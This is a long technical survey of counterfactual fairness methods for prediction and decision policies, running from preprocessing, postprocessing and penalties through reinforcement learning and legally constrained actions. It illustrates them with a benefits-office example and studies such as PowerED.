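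To check fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the Level 2 model was true. They fitted it to the data and used it to generate students with their original race and sex, then again with a different race or sex. They compared the two unfair methods' predictions for the original and altered students. The predictions shifted when race changed but hardly at all when sex changed, because sex had little influence on grades or LSAT scores in the fitted model.

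This check relies on the same causal model used to build the Level 2 predictor. That predictor was certain to pass, because race and sex do not affect K in that model. If K is the wrong factor, the check's results for the unfair methods are also unreliable. The check also compares only curves for the whole population, so it can miss individual gains and losses that cancel out.

In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers usually assess causal methods on simulated data that obey the assumptions, and that the aim was to see how the algorithm behaves with a limited sample. That is a fair defence of the algorithm, but it gives a law school no reason to believe in K, and the structural equations are largely untestable.

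One testable assumption is that the inferred factors are unrelated to race and sex. Rosenblatt and Witter checked it with a standard test that compares how each group's values rank among everyone's. They found no sign of a difference in K (p = 0.95). The Level 3 residuals failed the test, narrowly for college grades (p = 0.013) and by a wide margin for LSAT scores (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸). Subtracting averages can leave differences in the spread or shape of the scores, and here the more accurate of the two fair predictors still carried information about the students' groups.

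### Preprocessing the data

Later methods keep the causal model but apply it at a different stage. Preprocessing uses it to change the data before training, so any ordinary learning method can then be used. For a single decision, *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) replaces each person's features with the values they would have had in every group. Ana's score becomes the pair (65 outside the group, 55 inside it), and Ben's becomes (55, 45). Ana would have the same pair in either group, so no predictor trained on the pairs can treat her differently because of A. The method works only if the record determines U exactly.

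*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a related 2023 method by Zuo and colleagues. The method learns a representation of the actual and the counterfactual record and combines the two with an operation that ignores their order, such as an average. Ana would get 60 and Ben 50.

Both methods need the counterfactual scores, which a model with additive errors gives only if group membership shifts everyone by the same amount. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker assumption: each feature depends on A and one latent factor, and always rises with that factor. A person's rank within their group is then the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. Someone at the 30th percentile of one group would be at the 30th percentile of the other, so the builder can read their counterfactual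 score from the data. The paper's method is designed for sequences of decisions, but this first step also applies to a single decision.

This allows membership to lower some people's scores more than others', provided that the order of their scores stays the same. It does not cover the variant in which only some members lose ten points, because the score then depends on two unobserved things, U and whether the person received the deduction.

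*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) moves the data towards a fictitious world that meets chosen social and legal standards. Predictions in that world satisfy counterfactual fairness. They are also meant to be fair between groups, which the 2017 definition does not guarantee.

### Adjusting a trained model

Postprocessing corrects a model's output without changing the model, which helps when an office has bought a model it cannot retrain. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, run the model on a person's actual record and on the counterfactual record that places them in the other group. They then average the two predictions, weighting each by its group's share of the population. They prove that if the original model is the most accurate possible, the average is the most accurate prediction that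 satisfies counterfactual fairness. The proof requires that A and U are independent and that the record determines U.

In the city example, the regression predicted arrests as 4U + 2A, and half the residents were in each group. A resident's two predictions are 4U + 2 and 4U, so the adjusted prediction is their average, 4U + 1, whichever group the resident is in.

Zhou and colleagues also derive the price of fairness. For squared error, the unavoidable increase is

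Var(A) × the average over U of (E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²

This increase in mean squared error equals the squared effect of A on the outcome among people with the same U, multiplied by the variance of A. In the city, the variance of A is ¼ and the effect is 2, so the increase is ¼ × 4 = 1. This matches the adjusted prediction of the arrest records, which is always off by 1. For the car insurer, the increase is zero because accidents do not depend on race.

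These results assume correct counterfactuals. If the estimated counterfactual features are off by at most ε, and the model's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, the average gap between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions is at most Lε. Small errors can still matter. Suppose the city's analyst believes that race shifts the neighbourhood variable by 2.5, when the true shift is 2. Here ε is 0.5 and L is 4. The adjusted predictions become 4U for the group that originally received 2 points too many and 4U + 2 for everyone else, so the gap is as large as before but in the opposite direction.

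*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) works at Level 2, with a latent factor such as a student's ability. It also allows chance events to affect a person's features, so U and A need not determine them exactly. Under the paper's assumptions, counterfactual fairness means that among people with the same ability, predictions have the same distribution in every group.

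The method ranks a student's predicted grade among students of the same group and ability. It then finds the predicted grade at that rank in each group, for the same ability, and averages these grades, weighted by group size. For example, if the median prediction at some level of ability is 2.8 in one group and 3.2 in another of equal size, the median student at that level in each group gets 3.0.

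Ability varies continuously, so the method divides it into intervals. Narrow intervals group students of more similar ability but contain fewer of them. With the best width, the guaranteed limit on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as many students. Generali Lince and colleagues also prove that, in general, no other method can estimate the best fair predictor at a faster rate.

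In a comparison of Black and white students in the law school data, their method raised the error by 5.4 percent over the original model and left 0.9 percent of the original unfairness. Predicting from latent knowledge alone raised the error by 8.6 percent and left 0.15 percent. When a neural network inferred the latent factor instead, their method barely changed the error but left 20 percent of the unfairness. All these figures depend on the estimated latent factor, so they have the same circularity as the 2017 check. Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that bias can persist if the estimate is poor or still contains effects of A.

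Their version of the requirement is also weaker than the one applied to Ana. It redraws the chance events in the counterfactual world, whereas Ana kept all of her own circumstances. It therefore compares a student who had a bad exam day with students of equal ability who had all kinds of exam days.

A builder who can accept some unfairness can mix the original predictions with the fair ones. In the ideal case, an equal mixture leaves a quarter of the original unfairness, as Generali Lince and colleagues measure it, and adds a quarter of the squared error that the fair predictions alone would add. They also give a rule that uses the data to choose the mixture. With high probability, this rule keeps unfairness within a stated limit, provided the limit is not too small for the sample.

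### Penalising unfairness during training

A third approach, regularisation, trains the predictor to minimise prediction error plus λ times a measure of unfairness, where λ is a number the builder chooses. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) does this in two stages. A neural network based on a causal graph first generates counterfactual versions of the training records. The predictor then trains on both the real and generated records, with a fairness term in its training objective.

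*Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) penalises a transformer's attention matrices, the weights that determine how much each input influences the processing of the others. In its experiments, a small penalty weight λ had little effect on fairness, and larger values improved it. The paper suggests that an insurance regulator could require a strict setting for pricing and a looser one for customer retention.

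A regulator would still have to measure the remaining disparity, because λ does not set a maximum for it. The same value of λ can leave a large disparity on one dataset and a small one on another. Zhou and colleagues point out that methods of this kind cannot guarantee exact counterfactual fairness. A penalty can also target the wrong quantity. Kusner and colleagues criticise an earlier method that pushed a learned latent variable towards independence from A, because this independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness without a causal account of how the features arose.

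### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that this approach achieves little more than demographic parity, which needs no causal model. The first half of their argument is that predictions have the same distribution in every group if they depend only on U and U is independent of A. Kusner and colleagues had already stated a version of this for cases where the record determines U. This result gives auditors an easy test, since under these conditions a predictor that violates demographic parity cannot be counterfactually fair.

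In his reply, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 definition, accepts this half of the argument for the simplest causal graph but not in general. A predictor may use a proxy that is not a descendant of A. An applicant's region of birth might be one, and predictions based on it would differ between groups if some regions had more members of the disadvantaged group.

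The other half of the argument goes from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, declare its output to be the latent factor U, and define a new predictor that returns U. Changing A then leaves the prediction unchanged by construction. Silva objects that this confuses a mathematical construct with a real cause. Whether Ana would have received a different decision depends on how her scores in the two worlds are linked, and calling the output U does not determine that link.

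A policy can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. Suppose half of Ana's group score 45 and half score 55, while half of the other group score 55 and half score 65. The office approves the top half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. If being in Ana's group lowers everyone's score by ten points, the same people would be in the top half whichever group they belonged to, and the policy is counterfactually fair. But the data would look the same if the people who score 55 in Ana's group would also have scored 55 outside it, and those who score 45 would have scored 65. Changing anyone's group would then reverse the decision about them.

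Silva gives a continuous version, in which scores follow a bell curve in each group and the unknown is the correlation between the scores a person would have in the two groups. This correlation can't be estimated from data, because nobody is observed in both groups. Generali Lince and colleagues simulated a reversal of this kind, using a feature that rises with the latent factor in one group and falls with it in the other. A method that enforced only demographic parity left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness, while their own method left almost none.

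Silva is right about the equivalence itself. Rosenblatt and Witter's theorem holds when the builder has a predictor but no causal model and may invent one. An office cannot invent one, because it cannot choose how employers treat Ana.

Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments are more useful than their theorem. They tested two simple corrections on the law school data. One rescales each group's predictions to the average and spread of the whole population, and the other matches ranks within a group to ranks in the whole population. The errors were 0.919 and 0.921, lower than the 0.936 for the latent knowledge predictor. Both corrections passed the test for demographic parity and kept the order of students within each group, which Rosenblatt and Witter consider important for trust. In a sample of 40 Black men, the Level 2 and Level 3 predictors changed that order drastically.

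Matching ranks is counterfactually fair if a person's rank would be the same in either group. Zhang and colleagues assume this when they preprocess data. The assumption is causal, and a builder who can defend it may have good reason to choose the simple correction.

### Accuracy on unbiased data

The law school errors are measured against first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues believe are biased. A fair predictor may look inaccurate on such data because it does not reproduce the bias. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that how the predictor would perform on unbiased data, and which group fairness test it would pass, depend on how the bias arose.

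- With measurement error, the recorded outcome is wrong in a way that depends on A. Police may record more of the crimes that one group commits, for example. Counterfactual fairness then coincides with demographic parity.
- With selection on the outcome, both Y and A affect who enters the data. People with a disease are more likely to have a laboratory test, and so are wealthier people. Counterfactual fairness then coincides with equalised odds.
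- With selection on the features, X and A affect who enters the data, as when a bank has records only of people who chose to become its customers. Counterfactual fairness then coincides with calibration, which requires that people with the same prediction have the same rate of Y = 1 in each group.

Anthis and Veitch prove that under selection on the features, the most accurate counterfactually fair predictor on the biased data is also the most accurate predictor of any kind on unbiased data. The same holds for selection on the outcome if the overall distribution of Y is the same in both datasets. They give no such guarantee for measurement error, because the training data never contain the true outcome.

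They tested this on a standard income dataset, adding an artificial protected attribute and each kind of bias in turn. With measurement error, the fair predictor was less accurate than the unconstrained one on the biased data (77.0 against 82.8 percent) but more accurate on unbiased data (82.0 against 80.3 percent). A predictor trained on unbiased data reached 86.7 percent, so the fair predictor recovered only part of the accuracy lost to bias. With selection on the outcome, the fair predictor reached 86.6 percent on unbiased data, about the same as a predictor trained on unbiased data. With selection on the features, all the predictors scored about 87 percent.

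The theory assumes that the link between A and Y is "purely spurious". This means that, once A is known, only the part of X that A does not affect can give further information about Y. The assumption fails for the benefits office and the car insurer, because the applicant's score and the car's colour each mix U with the effect of A.

The violation matters in practice because the fair predictor in these experiments averaged the predictions with A set to 1 and to 0 but left X unchanged, whereas Zhou and colleagues recompute X as well. For the insurer, whose regression gives 3X − 6A, this shortcut produces 3X − 3. Drivers in the group that prefers red cars would pay 6 more than equally careful drivers outside it, twice the gap from leaving race out.

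Better accuracy on unbiased data also does not help a person who will face the bias after the decision. Silva describes a student who is admitted through a fair prediction and then faces the same obstacles at university that lowered her earlier grades. Silva suggests using the ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases and the fair one to rank everyone else. Institutions could also bear more of the burden of failure, for example by making it easy to transfer to a programme that suits the student better.

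## Turning predictions into a fair decision policy

A prediction affects nobody until someone acts on it, so an office with a fair predictor still has to choose a fair decision policy. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) points out that a decision can be fair at one cut-off and unfair at another. For example, the benefits office's three applicants have U values of 5, 15 and 25. With a cut-off of 60, the decision about Ana depends on her group, but at 45 the office approves all three whichever group they belong to, even though their scores depend on A just as much.

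### How unfairness returns after the prediction

If a prediction is exactly counterfactually fair and the policy uses nothing else, the decision is fair too, because the policy applies the same rule to the same distribution of predictions in both worlds. Most policies use other inputs as well. Suppose the office approves every claim with U of at least 10, then sends an inspector to any approved applicant whose recorded score is below 60. Ana gets her benefit in both worlds, but the inspector visits her only in the actual one, where her score is 55 instead of 65. Processing time can also make the decision depend on A, if claims with broken work records take longer to process and the office sets a higher cut-off for slow claims.

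A policy based only on nearly fair predictions can still be very unfair. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) describe a company that has hired 49 percent of its female applicants and 51 percent of its male applicants, and knows nothing about them except whether they are male or female. The most accurate score is therefore 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If the company now hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women, which widens the gap in hiring rates from 2 percentage points to 100.

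The margin complement is the thresholded result minus the score. It is +0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman, which accounts for the other 98 points of the gap. Under the paper's causal assumptions, the gap in the score equals the gap already present in past outcomes. An auditor can therefore tell, for each causal path, how much of the disparity the system inherited and how much its threshold added. A threshold can also remove a gap, as when scores of 0.6 and 0.9 both lead to a job offer.

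Uncertainty about U causes a similar problem. In the variant where only some group members lose ten points, Ana's estimated U is about 11.7, so the office approves her. If she were outside the group, the office could work out U exactly from her score. It would approve her if U were 15, which has probability two thirds, and refuse her if U were 5. Her average estimated U is the same in both cases, but her chance of approval is 100% as a group member and two thirds outside the group.

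### One cut-off on U is two cut-offs on the score

In the original example, the corrected policy approves claims with U of at least 10. Since U = X − 50 + 10A, this means

approve if X ≥ 60 when A = 0, and if X ≥ 50 when A = 1.

The policy looks neutral when written in terms of U, but it openly uses A to set a lower cut-off for one group.

Whether an organisation may do this depends on the country and the type of decision. American employers generally may not. The employment section of the U.S. Code (1995) lets them apply different terms under a genuine merit system if the differences do not result from an intention to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids them to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-off scores, on any of those grounds. Rewriting the policy as a single cut-off on X + 10A would not help,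 because X + 10A is an adjusted score.

Those provisions do not cover benefits. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds American public offices, and courts apply their strictest test to government decisions that classify people by race. In the European Union, the Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers social security and prohibits treating people less favourably because of racial or ethnic origin. It also allows member states to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to race, but a lower cut-off would not automatically qualify. An office would have to check current legislation and rulings in its field before using such a policy.

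If the law forbids using A, the office cannot keep the correction, because Ana and Ben have the same score. It would need other inputs that A does not affect.

### When the best policy can also be fair

An organisation usually wants a policy with the highest expected reward, such as the most correct decisions or the most profit. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) works out when such an optimal policy can also be counterfactually fair. It uses a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes for the decision and the reward. A policy responds to A if changing A would change the decision in at least one possible case. If every optimal policy responds to A, the task has a response incentive on A. The incentive depends on the task, not on the method used to find the policy.

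Carey and colleagues prove that a counterfactually fair optimal policy exists if and only if there is no response incentive on A. If some optimal policy never responds to A, changing a person's group doesn't change the decision under that policy. If every optimal policy responds to A, the organisation must give up some reward to be fair.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test that needs only the diagram.

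1. Delete the arrow into the decision from any input that gives no further information about the reward once the other inputs and the decision are known.
2. Look for a directed path from A to the decision. If none is left, the task has no response incentive on A. If one is left, an incentive is possible, and the equations determine whether it exists.

In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the causal diagram, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's education and later grades. Gender affects none of these, so the test deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction, and an optimal predictor can ignore gender. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains, even though race is not an input. Removing high school from the inputs would eliminate the incentive for predictions to depend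 on race, but the university would lose useful information.

At the benefits office, hiding A creates the incentive. Suppose the office gains 1 for approving a claim with U of at least 10 and loses 1 for approving any other. The two groups are the same size, and each has equal numbers of applicants with U = 5, 15 and 25. If the office sees both X and A, it can approve exactly the right claims, and this optimal policy does not respond to A. If it sees only X, it should refuse applicants with X = 45 and approve those with X = 65 or 75. At X = 55, half the applicants are like Ana and half are like Ben, so approving and refusing have the same average payoff. If the office approves them, someone with U = 5 gets the benefit only if they are outside the disadvantaged group. If it refuses them, the same is true of someone with U = 15. Every optimal policy therefore responds to A.

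Seeing A would not help the bank in the earlier example, where customers sometimes default because employers are prejudiced. When the reward depends on A, the most profitable policy may have to depend on A too.

The theorem applies to a task before anyone trains a model for it, so it can help in choosing inputs and a training objective. It guarantees only that a fair optimal policy exists, and training may produce an unfair one that earns the same reward. It also counts every path from A to the decision. Carey and colleagues leave a path-specific version to future work, but they suggest combining the theorem with a second test of whether the system would do better if it had access to A.

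The combined test is more lenient. In one example, an insurer's model predicts accidents from marital status and address. Race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents are recorded but not how many happen. The task has a response incentive on race because address helps to predict the records. Once the model has the address, knowing a driver's race would not improve the prediction. The combined test therefore finds no incentive to be unfair, even though the prediction would still change with the driver's race.

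### The same action can bring different benefits

So far, we have considered only whether the office takes the same action in both worlds. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this requirement, action fairness, from outcome fairness, which requires that the person benefit equally. Let x′ be the features that someone with features x and group a would have had in group a′, and let B be the resulting benefit.

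- Action fairness: π(d | a, x) = π(d | a′, x′) for every action d.
- Outcome fairness: E_π[B | a, x] = E_π[B | a′, x′], where E_π is the expected value under policy π.

The benefit B can differ from the reward the organisation maximises. For an insurer, the reward might be revenue, while B is the customer's welfare.

Bian and colleagues give the example of a job-training programme that admits people equally, although some cannot finish it because they lack transport or have to care for relatives. At the benefits office, suppose approval would be worth 100 to Ana if she were outside the disadvantaged group but only 80 if she were in it, because its members face delays in collecting the money. Refusal would be worth 0 in both cases.

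| Policy | Chance of approval (A = 1, A = 0) | Expected benefit (A = 1, A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve in both groups | 1, 1 | 80, 100 |
| Equalise the benefit | 1, 0.8 | 80, 80 |
| Refuse in both groups | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Approving Ana in both groups is fair in action but not in outcome. Equalising the benefit makes the outcome fair but not the action, and it leaves her worse off outside the group without helping her inside it. Only refusing her in both groups meets both requirements.

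Bian and colleagues derive the conditions for an outcome-fair policy to exist. By varying the chance of approval, an office can produce any expected benefit between the value of refusal and the value of approval. Such a policy therefore exists if the range for the person's actual group overlaps the range for the other group. Here the ranges are 0 to 80 and 0 to 100, so they overlap.

Meeting both requirements is harder, since the chance of approval must be the same in both groups. Let g₁ be the difference in benefit between the groups (A = 1 minus A = 0) if the office approves, and g₀ the difference if it refuses. A policy that approves with probability p is fair in both senses if

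p × g₁ + (1 − p) × g₀ = 0, so p = g₀ / (g₀ − g₁).

This gives a probability between 0 and 1 only if the two differences have opposite signs or one of them is zero. The solution is then unique, unless both differences are zero, in which case any p works. In Ana's case g₁ = −20 and g₀ = 0, so p = 0. If a charity paid 5 to refused members of her group, g₀ would be 5 and p would be 0.2. Her expected benefit would then be 20 in either group, far below the value of approval in either, so the existence of a doubly fair policy is no reason to adopt it.

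With more than two actions, an office may have a better choice. Suppose it could approve a claim and also help the applicant collect the money, so that approval with help is worth 100 in both groups. The difference between the groups is then zero for that action, and always choosing it meets both requirements without making Ana worse off.

### Learning a policy under both requirements

When no policy meets both requirements exactly, or the only one that does is unacceptable, an office has to trade them off. Bian and colleagues measure action unfairness as the average squared difference between a person's actual and counterfactual chances of approval. They measure outcome unfairness the same way, using expected benefits instead of chances of approval. They then choose the policy with the highest reward from the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which neither kind of unfairness can be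 reduced without increasing the other.

Their algorithm has four steps.

1. Estimate each person's counterfactual features, assuming that group membership shifts everyone's features by the same amount.
2. Estimate from past data how each action affects the reward and the benefit.
3. For each of several weights α between 0 and 1, find the policies that minimise the larger of α × action unfairness and (1 − α) × outcome unfairness. Among these, keep those with the smallest total unfairness.
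4. From all the policies kept, choose the one with the highest estimated reward.

The third step uses the larger of the two weighted terms because using their sum can miss good compromises. Suppose three policies have action and outcome unfairness of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). With weights of one half, the sums are 5, 6 and 5, and no other weights would make the middle policy the best. The larger weighted terms are 5, 3 and 5, so this method selects the middle policy.

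Because the estimates contain errors, the algorithm also keeps policies that come within a small margin of the minimum. Bian and colleagues prove that the learned policy's reward approaches that of the best policy on the true frontier as the sample grows. If the models are correctly specified, the difference shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Estimating counterfactual features adds an error that grows with the number of features.

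Bian and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, with gender as the protected attribute. The first covers 18,276 Belgian motor insurance customers, whom the policy labels as low or high risk. The second covers 335 students who applied to an entrepreneurship programme, and the reward is whether they went on to work in a start-up. The best policy for the students was to admit everyone, which is automatically fair in action, so the researchers capped admissions at the actual number, 179. These are the results under counterfactual fairness.

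| Policy | Insurance: reward | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness | Training: reward | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | −9.38 | 0.38 | 1.10 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Action fairness only | −10.40 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Outcome fairness only | −10.23 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Both | −10.18 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

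The training programme example supports the method better. The method removed most of the action unfairness and almost half of the outcome unfairness, while the estimated share of students who went into start-ups fell only from 23 to 22 percent. An adapted version of an older weighted-sum method did almost as well, with action unfairness of 0.10, outcome unfairness of 0.07 and the same reward.

The insurance results are less persuasive. Bian and colleagues describe the revenue loss of 0.80 as modest, but it is nearly four fifths of the loss from enforcing action fairness alone. The policy also barely differs from the one that considers only outcomes. The data contain no premiums, so Bian and colleagues generated them with a formula based on coverage, claims and gender. The formula omits the risk label that the policy is supposed to choose. The results therefore test the algorithm but do not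 show how relabelling customers would affect an insurer's revenue.

### Repeated decisions

Many organisations make a series of decisions about the same person, and each decision can affect the next. Reinforcement learning finds policies for these decisions by estimating which actions produce the most reward over time. Xₜ denotes a person's features at step t, and Dₜ denotes the action. The protected attribute A affects X₂ both directly and through X₁.

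*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* extends the definition to this setting. At each step, given a person's history and the actions they have already received, each action must have the same probability as it would if the person had belonged to another group. The definition holds those past actions fixed because otherwise whether a new policy counts as fair would depend on the policy that produced the data. This disadvantages people whom earlier decisions treated unfairly, because the definition does not correct for those decisions. If the office wrongly refused Ana in January and the refusal lowered her February score, the refusal stays in both the actual and counterfactual worlds. The paper also gives a stricter version that requires the same result for any past sequence of actions, but this lowers the reward.

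At every step, the method applies the replacement described earlier, which turns Ana's score of 55 into the pair (65, 55). Any policy that uses only such pairs and the past actions is counterfactually fair. If the process follows the same rules at every step, the best policy of this kind needs only the current pair. An office can then train the policy with standard reinforcement learning software.

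The pairs have to be calculated in order. Suppose that, given the office's first action, a person's next score averages

30 + 0.5 × X₁ − 10A

and that Ana's next score is 50. The formula gives an average of 47.5 for someone with her first score and group, so she did 2.5 points better than expected. Outside the group her first score would have been 65, which gives an average of 62.5. Adding her 2.5 points gives a counterfactual score of 65, and her second pair is (65, 50). Simply adding back the ten-point deduction would give 60 and miss the 5 points that carry over from her lower first score.

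The method also replaces each reward with the average of the rewards the person would have received in each group, weighted by group size. This step is needed to find the best fair policy, but not to make a policy fair. To use the policy, the office must store each person's earlier pairs and know their group, so the legal questions about using A apply here too.

Adding the same 2.5 points in both worlds assumes additive noise, meaning that chance and personal circumstances shift the score by the same amount in every group. Zhang and colleagues instead match ranks at every step. Suppose people with Ana's history score between 40 and 60 at the next step, while people outside the group with her counterfactual history score between 50 and 90, with every value in each range equally likely. If Ana scores 55, she is three quarters of the way up her range, and the same rank in the other range is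 80. The additive method would add the 5 points she scored above her group's average to the other group's average of 70, giving 75.

Zhang and colleagues assume a single latent factor, which they consider plausible when that factor is a patient's actual pain and the feature is the pain the patient reports. The assumption is less plausible when a factor has opposite effects in different groups. The method also needs more computation because it estimates many points of each distribution instead of one average.

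Both papers measure unfairness as the share of decisions that would differ if the person belonged to another group. In the 2025 simulations, with 100 to 2,000 people and ten decisions each, policies that used A or left it out were much less fair than the new method. The new method became fairer as the sample grew. A policy given the true counterfactuals was perfectly fair, so the new method's remaining unfairness came from estimation errors.

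Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which the noise was not additive. Only choosing actions at random was fairer than their method. The additive method was less fair than theirs, earned less reward and gave unstable results. Methods designed for single decisions also did worse, because they ignored effects that carry over from one step to the next. In both papers' simulations, the policy that used every input, including A, earned the highest reward.

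### The PowerED opioid study

Both teams also used data from PowerED, a trial of a 12-week programme for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week a reinforcement learning system chose one of three actions for each patient:

- an automated call of less than 5 minutes;
- a recorded call of 5 to 10 minutes;
- a live call of 20 minutes with a counsellor.

The system was designed to reduce opioid misuse while saving counsellors' time. It did not use protected attributes, but that did not make it fair. Earlier research had found that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, even though they are more sensitive to pain. A system that relies on reported pain could therefore give them fewer live calls than they need.

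The data cover 207 patients. The features are weekly scores for pain and for how much pain interferes with daily life, and the reward is 7 minus the patient's self-reported risk score for opioid use. Zhang and colleagues estimated the share of decisions that would change with each attribute.

| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all inputs, including A | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
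| Leaves out A | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Counterfactual sets, additive noise | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Counterfactual sets, rank matching | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Leaving out A removed most of the unfairness. Rank matching reduced it further for education, ethnicity and age, but increased it slightly for sex. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little connection with reported pain, in which case the correction adds more error than it removes.

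The results were similar in the 2025 analysis. Compared with leaving out A, the additive method lowered unfairness from 0.10 to 0.06 for education and from 0.21 to 0.16 for ethnicity, with smaller reductions for age and sex. The policy that used A tended to give more treatment to patients who were younger, more educated, male or not Hispanic.

Neither analysis reveals much about the trade-off between fairness and performance. In Zhang and colleagues' results, total reward over time ranged only from 56.92 to 57.49 across all policies and attributes, with standard deviations of about 0.5 to 0.8 between repeated runs. Even random calls came within half a point of the best policy. The fairness figures are also uncertain, because nobody observes what the system would have done for the same patient in another group. Zhang and colleagues calculated these counterfactuals with their own method, which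 could favour that method in the comparison. The 2025 paper generated them with a separate model, but tested its policies on only a fifth of the patients, about 41 people.

The reward also leaves out the counsellor time that live calls take. Neither method limits how many live calls a policy may assign, although the trial was meant to save counsellors' time.

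## Deciding when only some actions are allowed

Institutions can rarely choose freely among actions. A statute may rule out approval for some applicants, a safety rule may bar a treatment, or the budget may run out. The allowed action set, C(x), contains the actions an institution may take in a case with features x, before any fairness test. The fair action set is the part of C(x) that passes the test. An office that wants to restore an action needs to know whether it was missing from C(x) or failed the fairness test. Only lawmakers or a larger budget can restore an action to C(x), while the result of the fairness test depends on the causal model and the tolerance.

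### Actions allowed in both worlds

Suppose the benefits office can approve a claim, refuse it or refer it to a caseworker, and a statute forbids approval when the score is below 58. Ana scored 55, so the office can only refuse her claim or refer it. Tom has the same latent factor as Ana, U = 15, but he is outside the disadvantaged group, which gives him a score of 65. The office can take any of the three actions on his claim.

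If Tom had belonged to Ana's group, he would have scored 55, and his record would have been identical to hers. The office's policy uses only the record, so it would have treated him as it treats Ana. Counterfactual fairness therefore requires Tom's actual probability of approval to equal Ana's, which is zero, so the office cannot approve him even though the statute permits it.

The same reasoning applies whenever the record determines the counterfactual features, x′. Action fairness requires each action to have the same probability at x as at x′. An action outside C(x′) has probability zero at x′, so it must also have probability zero at x. A fair policy can therefore use only actions in C(x) ∩ C(x′), the actions allowed in both worlds. If A has more than two values, the action must be allowed under every value.

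| Latent factor U | Score and allowed actions if A = 1 | Score and allowed actions if A = 0 | Allowed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45: refuse, refer | 55: refuse, refer | refuse, refer |
| 15 (Ana, Tom) | 55: refuse, refer | 65: approve, refuse, refer | refuse, refer |
| 25 | 65: approve, refuse, refer | 75: approve, refuse, refer | approve, refuse, refer |

The statute permits approval at U = 18 or above for group members and at U = 8 or above for everyone else. A fair policy can approve only people with U of at least 18, so applicants outside the group need a score of 68, although the legal minimum is 58. Those scoring at least 60 but below 68 lose the benefit they would have received under the office's original cut-off of 60. Group members scoring 58 or 59 can gain it. Ana gains nothing from the change, and for people like her and Tom, the office has achieved equality only by making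 one of them worse off.

A tolerance τ relaxes this requirement slightly by letting the probability of each action differ by at most τ between the two worlds. Ana's probability of approval stays at zero, so the office can approve Tom with probability at most τ. With τ = 0.1, up to one in ten people like Tom would receive the benefit by lottery.

The two sets may also have no action in common. Suppose a second statute requires the office to approve everyone who scores 65 or more. The office must then approve Tom and must not approve Ana, so no lawful policy is fair. Their chances of approval differ by 1, and a tolerance of 1 would permit any policy.

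### Choosing a remedy

If the statute's purpose is to screen out weak claims, lawmakers could restate it in terms of U. A score of 58 corresponds to U = 8 for people outside the group, so a law requiring U of at least 8 would permit approval from a score of 58 outside the group and 48 inside it. The office could then approve both Ana and Tom. But this limit amounts to two cut-offs on the score, with the legal difficulties described earlier. Restating a limit in terms of U would also be wrong when the limit protects people from harm. If a drug is dangerous for patients with poor kidney function, a doctor cannot prescribe it to such a patient just because their kidneys would have been healthier had they belonged to another group.

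Another remedy is to add an action that is lawful in both worlds, such as a provisional payment. If the caseworker cannot revise the score, referral only postpones the problem, because the statute would still forbid approving Ana afterward, and approving Tom then would bring back the original disparity. The office could also act before it scores anyone, for example by helping applicants fill gaps in their work records, though that help would also need limits.

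| Response | Ana (A = 1, X = 55) | Tom (A = 0, X = 65) | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the statute only | refer | approve | the disparity remains |
| Follow the statute and the fairness requirement | refer | refer | Tom loses the benefit |
| Accept a tolerance of 0.1 | refer | approve with probability 0.1, otherwise refer | a lottery for people like Tom |
| Restate the limit as U ≥ 8 | approve | approve | a new law, and use of A |
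| Add a provisional payment | pay provisionally | pay provisionally | a law that permits it at both scores |

An office might instead try to equalise the benefit. Outcome fairness requires only an expected benefit that the office can produce in both worlds, even if no single action is allowed in both. Requiring both kinds of fairness leaves the office much less flexibility. In the earlier example where a charity paid 5 to refused members of Ana's group, the only policy that met both of Bian and colleagues' requirements approved her with probability 0.2. The statute forbids that policy, so the office cannot meet both requirements.

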